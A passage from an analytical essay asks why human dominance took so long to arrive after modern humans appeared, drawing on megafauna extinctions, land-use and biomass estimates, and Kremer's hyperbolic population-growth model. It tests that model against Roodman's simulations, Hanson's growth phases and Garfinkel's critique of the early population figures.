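People may not have intended the extinctions, or even noticed them. In the sloth example, hunters who lived for 50 years would see the animals become scarce, but they might assume that the herds had moved away. Causing extinctions also doesn't by itself show that a species is powerful in the way humans are now, since rats have wiped out many species of island bird. But rats mostly eat eggs and small birds on islands, while human hunters could kill elephant-sized animals across whole continents, a kind of power that no other primate has had.

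That power also depended on the prey. Modern humans lived among Africa's elephants, rhinoceroses and buffalo for well over 200,000 years without causing losses close to those in the Americas. African animals may have evolved to fear humans, or the most vulnerable species may have died out before modern humans appeared. Disease may also have limited the human population in Africa.

By this measure, humans first determined the fate of a continent's large animals about 50,000 years ago, in Australia. But ecological dominance requires power over most of the Earth's land, and Australia is a small part of it. Humans had the same effect on the Americas only by about 10,000 years ago, when some people were already farming.

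### Altered land

*People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use to map all of the Earth's land at 60 dates, starting at 10,000 BCE. It divides the land into cells of about 96 square kilometres and counts a cell as "wild" only if it has no people, crops, grazing or towns. Inhabited cells are "cultured" if farming, grazing and towns cover less than a fifth of their area, and "intensive" if they cover more.

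Ellis and colleagues estimate that people already lived on 72.5% of the land 12,000 years ago. They treat all of that land as shaped by its inhabitants, because archaeologists have found that hunter-gatherers burned vegetation, hunted, and spread useful plants. But they can count an area as shaped even if only a handful of people lived there. A family that sometimes burns a hillside alters the land, but hardly dominates it in the way a city or a cattle ranch does.

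The figure also depends heavily on the reconstruction. The new version has only 27.5% of the land wild around 10,000 BCE, whereas an earlier version had 82% still wild some 4,000 years later, in 6000 BCE. They differ because the new version spreads small populations more thinly and widely. Ellis and colleagues think even the new version underestimates early settlement, since it leaves nearly half of North America empty in 10,000 BCE despite much evidence of people there.

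In 2017, 51% of the land was in intensive use, 30% was cultured and 19% was wild. Human land use had spread mostly gradually until the late nineteenth century, when it accelerated. If people count as dominant once farms, pastures and towns have transformed half the land, they became dominant only in the industrial era. They were dominant at least 12,000 years ago if living on most of the land and altering it a little is enough. That date could be much earlier, because the maps don't go back any further.

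Other kinds of human may also have changed the landscape. *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* examines this possibility for a period more than 100,000 years before the first farms. According to the paper, researchers have no good way to separate the effects of early humans from those of climate and grazing animals, so this evidence can't yet support a firm date.

### Share of mammal biomass

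*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates biomass, the total weight of living tissue, by the carbon it contains. By its estimates, humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, livestock 0.1 and wild mammals 0.007. Humans and their livestock therefore make up about 96% of mammal biomass.

The biomass of wild land mammals is now only 0.003 gigatonnes, about a seventh of the 0.02 gigatonnes that Bar-On and colleagues estimate for the time before the megafauna extinctions. Whaling and other hunting cut the biomass of sea mammals to about a fifth of its former level. The total for all mammals has still risen about fourfold, because humans and livestock have gained far more biomass than wild mammals have lost.

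This change is recent. *Circling the drain* cites estimates of about four million people and some 300 million tonnes of vertebrates 11,000 years ago, though the vertebrate figure leaves out several groups. Human hunters had already helped to wipe out most of the world's largest animals, but at 50 kg each, four million people would weigh only 200,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the vertebrate total.

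The figures from Bar-On and colleagues can also be used to estimate roughly when humans overtook wild land mammals in biomass. If 7.3 billion people contain 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, about 370 million people would contain as much as the wild land mammals alive today, and about 2.4 billion would contain as much as those alive before the extinctions. The human population passed the lower number in the Middle Ages and the higher one shortly before 1950. Wild mammals were declining throughout, so humans alone must have overtaken them between those dates. Humans and livestock together overtook them earlier.

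Estimates of wild mammal biomass are still disputed. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend their 2023 global estimate against critics who used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for 158 species. They call the critics' population figures unreasonably high and point out that ten species account for about 85% of that 55 million tonnes. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with humans. If 15% of body weight is carbon, as Bergman and colleagues assume, humans weigh about 400 million tonnes, seven times the critics' figure.

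The estimate for the time before the extinctions is much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that journalists and campaigners have ignored this uncertainty. In their main calculation, Bergman and colleagues put the former biomass of large land animals at about 0.03 gigatonnes of carbon. When they recalculated it from the huge herds of bison and elephants that still existed in the nineteenth century, they got about 3 gigatonnes, a hundred times as much. The higher figure is probably too high, because it exceeds the 2 gigatonnes that Bar-On and colleagues estimate for all animals alive today, including insects and fish. If it were right, humans and livestock would still not have come close to replacing the biomass that was lost.

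A more recent measure multiplies the mass of each species by the distance it travels. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* reports that people now exceed all other land animals put together on this measure. The calculation includes travel in vehicles, so it reflects industrial technology as well as human numbers.

### Chapman's claim about chimpanzees

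Over the last 50,000 years, people wiped out many of the largest land animals on several continents, so Chapman's claim that humans were long no more powerful than chimpanzees is wrong about that period. Long before modern humans appeared, an extinct relative, *Homo erectus*, had already spread from Africa across southern Asia and into Europe.

His argument is stronger for the earlier part of the delay. There is no good evidence that modern humans had a large effect on other species during their first 200,000 years. They had fire and stone-tipped weapons, which chimpanzees lacked, but better tools didn't necessarily give them more effect on the world. Before about 70,000 years ago, people rarely lived in the forests of West and Central Africa, which are among the chimpanzee's main habitats, and chimpanzees may well have outnumbered them there.

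Even this milder version may be too strong. Sandom and colleagues mention signs that early humans or their relatives drove some large African animals to extinction, by hunting or competition, well before modern humans existed. The evidence is thin, but if they did, human power over other large species began before the modern human brain evolved.

The extinctions are mixed evidence for steep returns to intelligence. Neanderthals and other early humans lived among Eurasia's large animals for hundreds of thousands of years, and the worst losses there came only after modern humans arrived. This could mean that a modest mental advantage over Neanderthals brought much more power. But the losses were smaller in Eurasia than in the Americas, and smaller still in Africa, which supports Renfrew's point that something besides intelligence mattered.

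### How long the delay lasted

The table gives the length of the delay for several starting and ending points. It uses a round date of 50,000 years ago for the first continental extinctions, which happened in Australia. If people reached Australia later, the delays in that column would be several thousand years longer.

| Delay begins | Ends with first continental extinctions (about 50,000 years ago) | Ends with farming (about 12,000 years ago) | Ends with industry (about 250 years ago) |
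|---|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 288,000 years | nearly 300,000 years |
| About 100,000 years ago | 50,000 years | 88,000 years | nearly 100,000 years |
| About 50,000 years ago | almost none | 38,000 years | nearly 50,000 years |

Sceptics about steep returns to intelligence, including Chapman, tend to use the top row of the table and treat the delay as ending with farming or industry. Someone who believes in steep returns can choose the bottom left-hand corner. Klein's late date for modern minds leaves hardly any delay to explain.

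Each side is strict about one date and lenient about the other, where the dates are when people first had modern minds and when they gained power. The sceptic accepts a modern face and a large brain as enough for a modern mind, but doesn't count the extermination of giant animals as power. The believer does count it, but requires a full set of modern behaviour before accepting that people had modern minds. The delay is about 250,000 years if we are lenient about both dates, and nearly 50,000 if we are strict about both.

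## How a small population slows invention

Few people were alive for most of the delay, whichever dates we choose for it. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) puts the world population 12,000 years ago at about four million, less than half the population of London today. If everyone has a similar chance of inventing something useful, four million people will invent far less than eight billion. They will also find fewer ways to feed a larger population, so their numbers will stay small and the next invention will be slow to arrive.

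The economist Michael Kremer put this loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, whereas only one person can eat a given fish. Designing a fish hook takes the same effort whether ten people copy it or ten million. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle, which can light another without growing dimmer.

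*Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) describes Kremer's model as a synthesis of two older views. Thomas Malthus thought that the food supply limits the population, while the economist Ester Boserup thought that crowding drives people to improve their farming. Kremer kept the link from population to invention but doubted that need was the reason for it. If need drove invention, people should have tried less hard to invent as they became richer, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. In his model, a larger population has more ideas because it has more people to think of them.

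### Deriving the model

The model begins with how much people produce:

Y = A × p^a

Y is total output, which for most of history was largely food. A is the level of technology, and p is the number of people. Land is also an input, but its amount is fixed, so we can measure it in units that make it 1 and leave it out. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much output extra workers add on the same land. If a is 2/3, doubling the number of people raises output by only 59%, so each person has about a fifth less than before.

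Income per person is Y divided by p, or A / p^(1−a). In a Malthusian economy, as in the valley with the new fishing net, this always returns to the same level, usually called subsistence. It needn't be the edge of starvation, only the income at which births and deaths balance. If we choose units that make subsistence income equal to 1, then A / p^(1−a) = 1, and so

p = A^(1/(1−a))

If a is 2/3, the exponent is 3, so technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people. The population can grow this much because the additional people also work. Eight times as many people with technology twice as good produce eight times as much, so each person is as poor as before. History roughly fits this pattern until recently. Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology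 and population both grew greatly.

Next comes invention. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea in any year, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is research productivity per person, the fraction by which one person raises the world's technology in an average year. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives the example of a population ten times as large, which has ten times as many potential inventors and so technology that grows ten times as fast. The equation treats each idea as a percentage improvement. Kremer justifies this by assuming that better technology helps people invent just as it helps them produce everything else.

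We can now combine the two halves. Since p = A^(1/(1−a)), the population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology does. With a at 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Therefore

growth rate of p = k × p, where k = g/(1−a)

This is hyperbolic growth. By contrast, bacteria with unlimited food multiply exponentially, at the same percentage rate however many there are, and animals with limited food multiply more slowly as they become more numerous.

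The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/p, one divided by the population. In a short time, p rises by a fraction k × p for each year that passes, so 1/p falls by the same fraction of itself. That fraction of 1/p is just k, because the p cancels. So 1/p falls by k every year, whatever the size of the population, and anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. If we call that date T and the present date t, then 1/p = k(T − t), which means that

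p(t) = 1 / (k(T − t))

As t approaches T, the population in the model becomes infinite. Kremer knew this couldn't happen. In a fuller version of the model, the population takes time to respond to higher incomes. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so they become richer, and richer parents have fewer children. Roodman reads such infinities as signs that a model is being used outside the range where it is accurate. T is still useful as a rough date for when growth becomes very fast.

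### A worked example

We can calculate k from any year with a known population and growth rate. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people and, according to Roodman, the population was growing by 2.1% a year. Dividing 0.021 by 3.5 billion gives a k of 6 × 10⁻¹². When a is 2/3, g is a third of k, so one person living for one year improves the world's technology by two parts in a trillion.

The choice of year doesn't matter much. World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World* and *Population, Total for World* give a k of 5.8 × 10⁻¹² for 1968 and 6.6 × 10⁻¹² for 1963, when growth was at its highest. A more serious worry is that the world in the 1960s was not a Malthusian economy, because people were having large families and getting richer at the same time. But Kremer got a similar value, about 5.2 × 10⁻¹², when he fitted the relationship to population estimates for the last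 million years.

Kremer's figure for the population in 300,000 BCE is one million. At that size, the growth rate is k times a million, or 0.0006% a year, so the whole species gains six people a year. The time left before the curve turns vertical is 1/(k × p), or about 167,000 years. Since the population is inversely proportional to the time left, it doubles when half of that time has gone, after about 83,000 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

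| Population | Years to double | Years until the curve turns vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83,000 | 167,000 |
| 4 million | 21,000 | 42,000 |
| 100 million | 830 | 1,700 |
| 1 billion | 83 | 167 |
| 3.5 billion | 24 | 48 |

People are equally inventive in every row of the table, and nothing happens between one row and the next to set off faster growth.

In the last row, population becomes infinite in about 2016. By then the actual growth rate had been falling for half a century, and in 2024 it was 0.96%, according to FRED.

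### The delay in person-years

A person-year is one person living for one year. In the model, a given number of person-years always raises the population by the same percentage, whether a million people live them over a thousand years or a billion people live them in one. The population doubles after ln 2 / k person-years, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That is about 116 billion person-years when k is 6 × 10⁻¹².

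We can check this against the table. The population takes 83,000 years to grow from one million to two million and averages 1.39 million over that time, which makes 116 billion person-years. It takes 83 years to grow from one billion to two billion and averages 1.39 billion, which makes the same total. The eight billion people alive now reach that total in less than 15 years.

On this account, the delay was long because a small population does little thinking in total each year. Early humans may have been as inventive as anyone since and still have needed 83,000 years to do as much thinking as people now do in 15 years.

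Estimates of how many people have ever lived support the idea that there were few people to invent things for most of human history. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) multiplies the number of births in each of 12 periods since 190,000 BCE by the average length of life, giving a total of 3.7 trillion years of human life. Only 8.7% of that total came before 8000 BCE, though that is 95% of the time. The share is uncertain. The paper's table implies an average population of less than a million between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, which is inconsistent with its growth from two million to five million over the same period. With a population that fits those endpoints, the share before 8000 BCE would be about 11%. The birth counts also assume much shorter lives than the paper uses in its multiplication, and using the shorter lives would make an even larger share of the total recent.

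Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) counts from 50,000 BCE and gets a much smaller total, 1.65 trillion person-years, but finds the same concentration in recent centuries, with half of those years lived after 1309.

The same post points out a problem with treating all these years alike. Most of the people who have ever earned a doctorate are alive now, so most scientific thinking is happening in parallel. A billion people can try a billion things in a year, but they can't finish a long job that quickly if each step has to wait for the one before. If inventing farming took a long series of steps in a fixed order, calendar years mattered as well as person-years.

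In the model, everyone also benefits from every idea at once. Kremer thought this reasonable over very long periods, since techniques such as the use of fire had time to spread across the world. But a few million people scattered over several continents would often have reinvented what a distant band already knew, and small groups can also lose techniques.

### The missing 30,000 years

We can test the example by starting it at 10,000 BCE, when farming was about to begin and about four million people were alive. In the model, the curve turns vertical 42,000 years later, around 32,000 CE. Population growth actually peaked about 12,000 years after the starting point, 30,000 years earlier than in the model.

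Most of the error is in the first two doublings, from four million people to 16 million, which should have taken about 31,000 years. In Kremer's table of past populations, the world reached 16 million by about 2800 BCE, after only about 7,000 years.

If we start earlier, the model errs in the other direction and predicts growth that is too fast. With one million people in 300,000 BCE, the curve should have turned vertical in about 133,000 BCE, long before farming began. The model predicts that the population would grow from one million to four million in 125,000 years, but in the same table it takes 290,000.

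The table also allows a rough count of the person-years behind each doubling, if we assume steady growth between its dates.

| Period | Growth in population | Person-years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 10,000 BCE | 1 million to 4 million | about 290 billion |
| 10,000 to 500 BCE | 4 million to 100 million | about 28 billion |
| 500 BCE to 1968 | 100 million to 3.5 billion | about 175 billion |

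The model requires 116 billion person-years in every row. On these figures, a person-year added about ten times as much to population growth in the millennia after farming began as it had before. From 10,000 BCE to 1968 the errors nearly cancel, since people lived about 1.03 trillion person-years and the model requires 1.13 trillion. But the model gets the timing badly wrong, because when the population is small, a modest error in person-years is a very large error in years.

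Some of the discrepancy may come from bad population figures. The oldest are Edward Deevey's. According to Birchenall, Deevey assumed that people had occupied steadily more land at steadily higher densities, and later admitted that his treatment "was not very professional". The time left in the model is inversely proportional to the starting population, so halving the population doubles the time. Kremer mentions estimates of ten million people in 10,000 BCE, which would leave about 17,000 years and remove most of the discrepancy. According to Our World in Data, the population before then was often well under one million. Starting with half a million people, the model would leave 333,000 years, close to the whole length of the delay.

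Kremer ran into the same problem when he started from 10,000 BCE. To match the growth of the Old World alone from then to 1500, he needed a k more than six times the one he had fitted to the full record. He suggested that the starting population he used might be too low, that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with Eurasia to count as part of the same region, and that the formula leaves out random shocks. When he assumed ten million people at the start and treated the world as a single unit, he needed a k of only 8.5 × 10⁻¹². He accepted that the discrepancy might also reflect faults in the model.

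The population figures probably don't explain everything, because farming, unlike most earlier inventions, made others worthwhile, such as ploughs, granaries and irrigation. Kremer suggested that the model predicts too few people in the Americas because farming there may have been a group of related inventions, each making the next more likely. He also cited the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued that people in larger populations are each more inventive because they have more contact with others and can specialise. Renfrew argued that new ideas came from settled life. On each of these accounts, g rises after 10,000 BCE, whereas the simple model keeps it constant.

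Shocks may also have made population growth in the Pleistocene slower than the model predicts. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that they badly set back a population that follows Kremer's rule. If the climate worsens and the land can feed only half as many people, the effect is the same as a loss of technology, and growth slows to what it was when the population was last that small. In the worked example, halving a population of two million would undo 83,000 years of growth. A population that suffers such shocks often enough may never become large.

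The assumption of fixed land is also wrong for this period, because people were spreading into new continents. Some of the growth from one million to four million must have come from the extra land, so technology was improving even more slowly than one would infer from the population figures.

A small population can therefore explain why the delay lasted tens or even hundreds of thousands of years, but not why it ended when it did. Either something made people's efforts much more productive after about 10,000 BCE, or something had held them back until then.

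### What the model assumes about intelligence

Intelligence appears in the model only as part of g. A larger population contains proportionally more people who are, in Kremer's words, "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas. But g also includes everything else that affects how many useful ideas a person has, such as free time, teaching and political institutions. Kremer expected most of these other factors to vary from place to place and average out over very long periods. The simple model treats g, and therefore intelligence, as constant.

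That is a bold assumption for a record that begins a million years ago. Kremer starts with *Homo erectus* because, he argues, a species that invented tools should follow the model. Collins objects that skull volume has since grown from around 900 cubic centimetres to 1,350. The assumption is easier to accept for the delay itself, because brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. It is still doubtful, because language should have raised g whenever it appeared. Roodman prefers to leave out the time before language, when a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it. He puts the evolution of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the much earlier separation of southern Africans.

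If g is zero in the model, technology never improves, and Kremer notes that the population behaves much like that of any animal with fixed resources, growing until it reaches the limit of its food supply. If g is above zero, however small, growth eventually accelerates. Someone who believes in steep returns to intelligence could argue that this is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and that a small mental change could turn one kind of history into the other. But with a very small g, the acceleration would take a very long time. The step from no lasting invention to some is also a special case, and doesn't show how much a species that already invents things would gain by becoming somewhat cleverer.

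Doubling g would also double k and halve every duration in the worked example. One million people would become two million in 42,000 years, after 58 billion person-years. We can't calculate from the model how much intelligence would have to increase to double g.

Collins and his colleagues Juerg Weber and Boris Baer extended the model so that inventive ability, which they call "innovative potential", evolves. It could include willingness to take risks as well as intelligence. A larger population produces more mutations, including some that make people more inventive, so ability and numbers rise together. A population that has become more inventive also recovers faster from shocks, because it keeps its ability when its numbers fall. As the population grows, the acceleration in growth comes mostly from the rising number of people and less and less from further gains in ability. Populations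 with more ability still grow much faster.

This extension depends on its own uncertain assumptions. If everyone can copy an invention, the inventor gains no survival advantage, so natural selection doesn't favour inventiveness. Collins admits that the first version mostly dismisses this problem by appealing to prestige and secrecy. A later version assumes that inventive people also make better use of inventions, and gives similar results. Both versions assume that population growth is proportional to innovative potential, and nobody has measured how innovative potential depends on intelligence. People 10% cleverer than us might have a g that is 10% higher or ten times higher, and Kremer's model would fit our species' history equally well in either case.

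## How well accelerating growth fits the record

If the delay was the flat early part of one accelerating curve, population should have grown faster as it grew larger throughout human history, not only since the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for this is good for the last few centuries, disputed back to about 10,000 BCE, and very thin before then, when most of the delay took place.

### The doomsday equation

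The best-known curve of this kind comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958 and fitted an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power. The best-fitting power was about 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to population itself. Kremer later derived the same relationship from economics.

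Von Foerster and his colleagues' choice of a Friday the thirteenth suggests that they were partly joking, but their curve matched population growth well for decades. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. According to Willms, the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind around then, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

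The date at which the curve reaches infinity has passed, and the curve turned out to be far too high. On a curve like this, population is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. In 1960 there were about three billion people and 66 years left. By 2020 only a tenth of that time was left, so there should have been 30 billion people, but there were about 7.8 billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues' curve fitted two thousand years of data, then failed within a few decades when the way people lived changed. That failure is only weak evidence against Kremer's explanation of the delay, because his fuller model allows for a slowdown once people become rich enough to have fewer children, and early humans were not rich. The curve's earlier fit is also weak support for his explanation, since it used no figures from before the year 0, some 10,000 years after the first farms. Extending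 a curve backwards from farmers to foragers could fail in a similar way.

### Kremer's regression

Kremer divided the past million years into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with the average growth rate during it. If his model is right, plotting growth rate against population should give points near a straight line through zero. There would be no connection between the two if technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population.

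The growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for every extra billion people, the fitted line passes very close to zero, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope hardly changes when Kremer leaves out everything before 200 BCE, so the result does not depend on the doubtful ancient figures.

That also means the ancient figures contribute very little to the fit. Only three of the 37 periods begin before 10,000 BCE, and Kremer took all three populations from Deevey. On a scale that runs to billions of people, all three are close to zero. The line's growth rate at zero population has a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, of 0.036% a year. That is about 80 times Kremer's growth rate for 300,000 to 25,000 BCE, which is 0.00044% a year.

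Kremer knew that the early figures were poor. He argued that the errors must be tiny in absolute terms, because early growth was certainly tiny, and that absolute errors are what matter in a regression. This is a fair defence of the claim that growth has sped up over history, but the length of the delay depends on proportional errors. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the standard error fell to 0.00115%, still more than twice the early growth rate of 0.00044% a year. A population growing at that rate doubles in about 158,000 years. Adding one standard error to the rate shortens the doubling time to about 44,000 years.

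Kremer also repeated the test on three other sets of population figures. Two of them begin only in the first century CE. The third, Deevey's own, has 86.5 million people in 4000 BCE, when Kremer's main series has seven million. Although these estimates differ by a factor of 12, the two series give almost identical slopes, 0.522 and 0.524. A test so insensitive to the number of farmers 6,000 years ago provides little evidence about foragers 200,000 years ago.

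To check whether the industrial revolution explains the whole pattern, Kremer calculated average population growth over long periods. It was under 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. If the figures are roughly right, growth sped up long before there were factories. But the growth rate rose less than population did. In Kremer's table, the average population between the year 1 and 1600 was about 13 times as large as in the 10,000 years before, while the growth rate only doubled.

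One of his statistical checks suggests a similar problem, since growth before 200 BCE was higher than the line implies. He thought people might have been settling new land or still evolving biologically. Either would mean that something besides the number of inventors affected early growth.

### Landmasses separated by the sea

Kremer's other test avoids most of these difficulties because it compares places instead of periods. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which flooded the land bridges that had joined some parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby then had almost no contact with one another until after 1492. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger landmasses had more people and, on Kremer's account, should have invented more.

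For the predictions in the table, Kremer assumed that every landmass started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and that land was equally good everywhere. He then chose the research productivity that gives the right density for the Old World in 1500, and used it to calculate the densities of the other landmasses.

| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
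| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | not given |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians did too, but they had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost some tools their ancestors used. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the chance of the five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120 if technology had nothing to do with initial population.

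Australia is the closest thing we have to a second case of the delay. In Kremer's model, its population density rises by only about a tenth in 11,500 years, the time the Old World took to get from the first farms to the voyages of Columbus. Australians had modern minds on any reasonable dating of when such minds appeared, so this directly supports the idea that a small population of capable people can go thousands of years without a transformation.

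The odds of 1 in 120 overstate the case, however, because population is not the only thing that varies with land area. A larger landmass is also likely to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and more kinds of climate. Differences like these could put the landmasses in the same order even if people everywhere were equally inventive and population size made no difference. More than half of Australia is desert, so low rainfall may be the main reason for its low population density.

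The model also does poorly on the Americas, which were more than six times as densely populated as it predicts. The sea separated Britain from Europe around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later and metalworking about 1,700 years after that. Kremer counts this in the model's favour because the isolated island fell behind, but it is equally good evidence that contact with other populations matters as well as population size.

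### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thinks output is a better guide to a society's capacity for invention than population is. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early values are therefore just population figures multiplied by a constant.

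Roodman's main improvement was to add random shocks to the model, whereas in Kremer's simple equation a given starting population always leads to the same future. Growth still tends to speed up as output rises, but the shocks raise or lower output and later growth continues from the new level, so a plague affects the following centuries as well as its own. Roodman fitted the model to the data and used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories.

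The real history falls mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In nearly all the simulations, output eventually goes to infinity. The median date for this is 1527 in simulations starting in 10,000 BCE. In those starting from the actual output of 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Among 20 plotted simulations, one went to infinity by 3000 BCE, while some had not done so by 5000 CE. If the model is even roughly right, chance alone could have moved the end of slow growth by thousands of years. In that case, an explanation of the delay needs to account for its approximate length, but we shouldn't read much into the exact date when it ended.

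Roodman also used the model to test whether the industrial revolution was a break with the past. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of forecasts made from the data before those dates. Three such high results in a row are unlikely to be chance, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past. Growth since 1990, by contrast, has been slower than the model predicts.

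Roodman could not run the same test on the beginning of farming, since his data start there. He left out earlier dates because the figures for them are especially conjectural, and because he doubts that ideas could spread in the same way before language. The fit therefore omits about 288,000 of the last 300,000 years, including the entire delay if it ended with farming. His curve is good evidence that growth has tended to speed up since farming began, but it does not test whether foragers were on the same curve.

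### Separate phases of growth

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has come in distinct phases. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) treats the world economy as a combination of parts that each grow exponentially. A new part starts very small inside the old economy but grows much faster and eventually overtakes it. The table gives the phases in Hanson's preferred version of the model.

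| Phase | Time to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The date for industry is late because that transition was gradual. Hanson's figures suggest that the old and new economies helped each other grow, so output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. Farming replaced hunting more abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour.

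Hanson's model of exponential growth phases fits his data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbolic curve. But his model also has more adjustable numbers, which make a close fit easier to achieve. His simplest version adds together four exponentials, each with its own starting size and growth rate, so it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbolic curve needs only two or three.

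The hunting phase is based on little data. Hanson replaced Deevey's early populations with two estimates from more recent research, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Growing from 10,000 people to four million takes between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years over two million years. His doubling time comes almost entirely from this calculation. We could draw either a steady exponential or an accelerating curve through so few points.

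At Hanson's hunting rate, though, the population would have grown only 2.4-fold in the 288,000 years before farming, and its growth rate would have been no higher than that of *Homo erectus* more than a million years earlier. The evolution of modern brains would have made no visible difference to growth, as a sceptic about steep returns to intelligence would expect. But his data contain no population estimates between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE, so they can't show whether the growth rate changed when modern humans appeared.

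Separate phases also imply that something specific had to end the delay. On a single curve, growth speeds up gradually, and no particular event is needed to move people beyond foraging. In Hanson's model, growth within a phase never speeds up, so foragers would have continued to double every 224,000 years until a new way of living began. He suggests that a new phase may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that people may find it by chance, with more chances in a larger economy. In either case, population affects how long the delay lasts, because a larger population of foragers would have started farming sooner.

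A phase can also begin long before it shows up in world totals. According to Hanson, farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they made up most of the economy. He thought another phase might start the same way, perhaps with computers doing most human work. If it sped up growth as much as earlier transitions did, output would double every one to three weeks. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he says the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a phase within a century. Still, neither his model nor the single curve gives any reason to expect slow growth in the future.

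### Where the population figures come from

All these fits depend on population estimates for times thousands of years before any census. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace the sources of Kremer's estimates. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

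Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* explains how researchers estimate past populations. Genetic evidence can show that a population grew or shrank, but the methods aren't yet precise enough to give reliable world totals. Archaeologists can count sites, bones and tools, on the assumption that more people leave more behind, but old remains disappear, and the amount people leave also depends on how they live. So nearly all world totals are educated guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied Kremer's figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900, estimated earlier populations partly from how densely gorillas live today.

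Later researchers often adjust earlier guesses instead of making new ones. A 2017 dataset that Newberry considers the best available is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas for dates before the middle of the twentieth century, and the atlas relied heavily on work from the 1940s. Several sources put the population in 10,000 BCE at about four million, but they may all be based on the same guess.

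There is also a risk of circularity. Someone who has to fill in a population for 7000 BCE will probably draw a smooth line from a small early number to a larger later one, which can look like evidence of a law. Kremer considered this and pointed out that McEvedy and Jones seem to have imagined population rising after great inventions and then levelling off, which is not his model. He added that random errors in the figures would tend to hide the relationship he found. These points make it less likely that his result comes from a bias in the data, but the early figures are still guesses.

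#### Garfinkel's other objections

Garfinkel concluded that there is very little evidence for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the data fit a single transition at least as well as a continuous acceleration. He also found that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth if we use more recent data to estimate a key parameter. His reading on the history of agriculture suggested that invention did less to raise early populations than the model assumes. He guesses that human evolution and changes in climate and environment account for most of the variation in population before farming.

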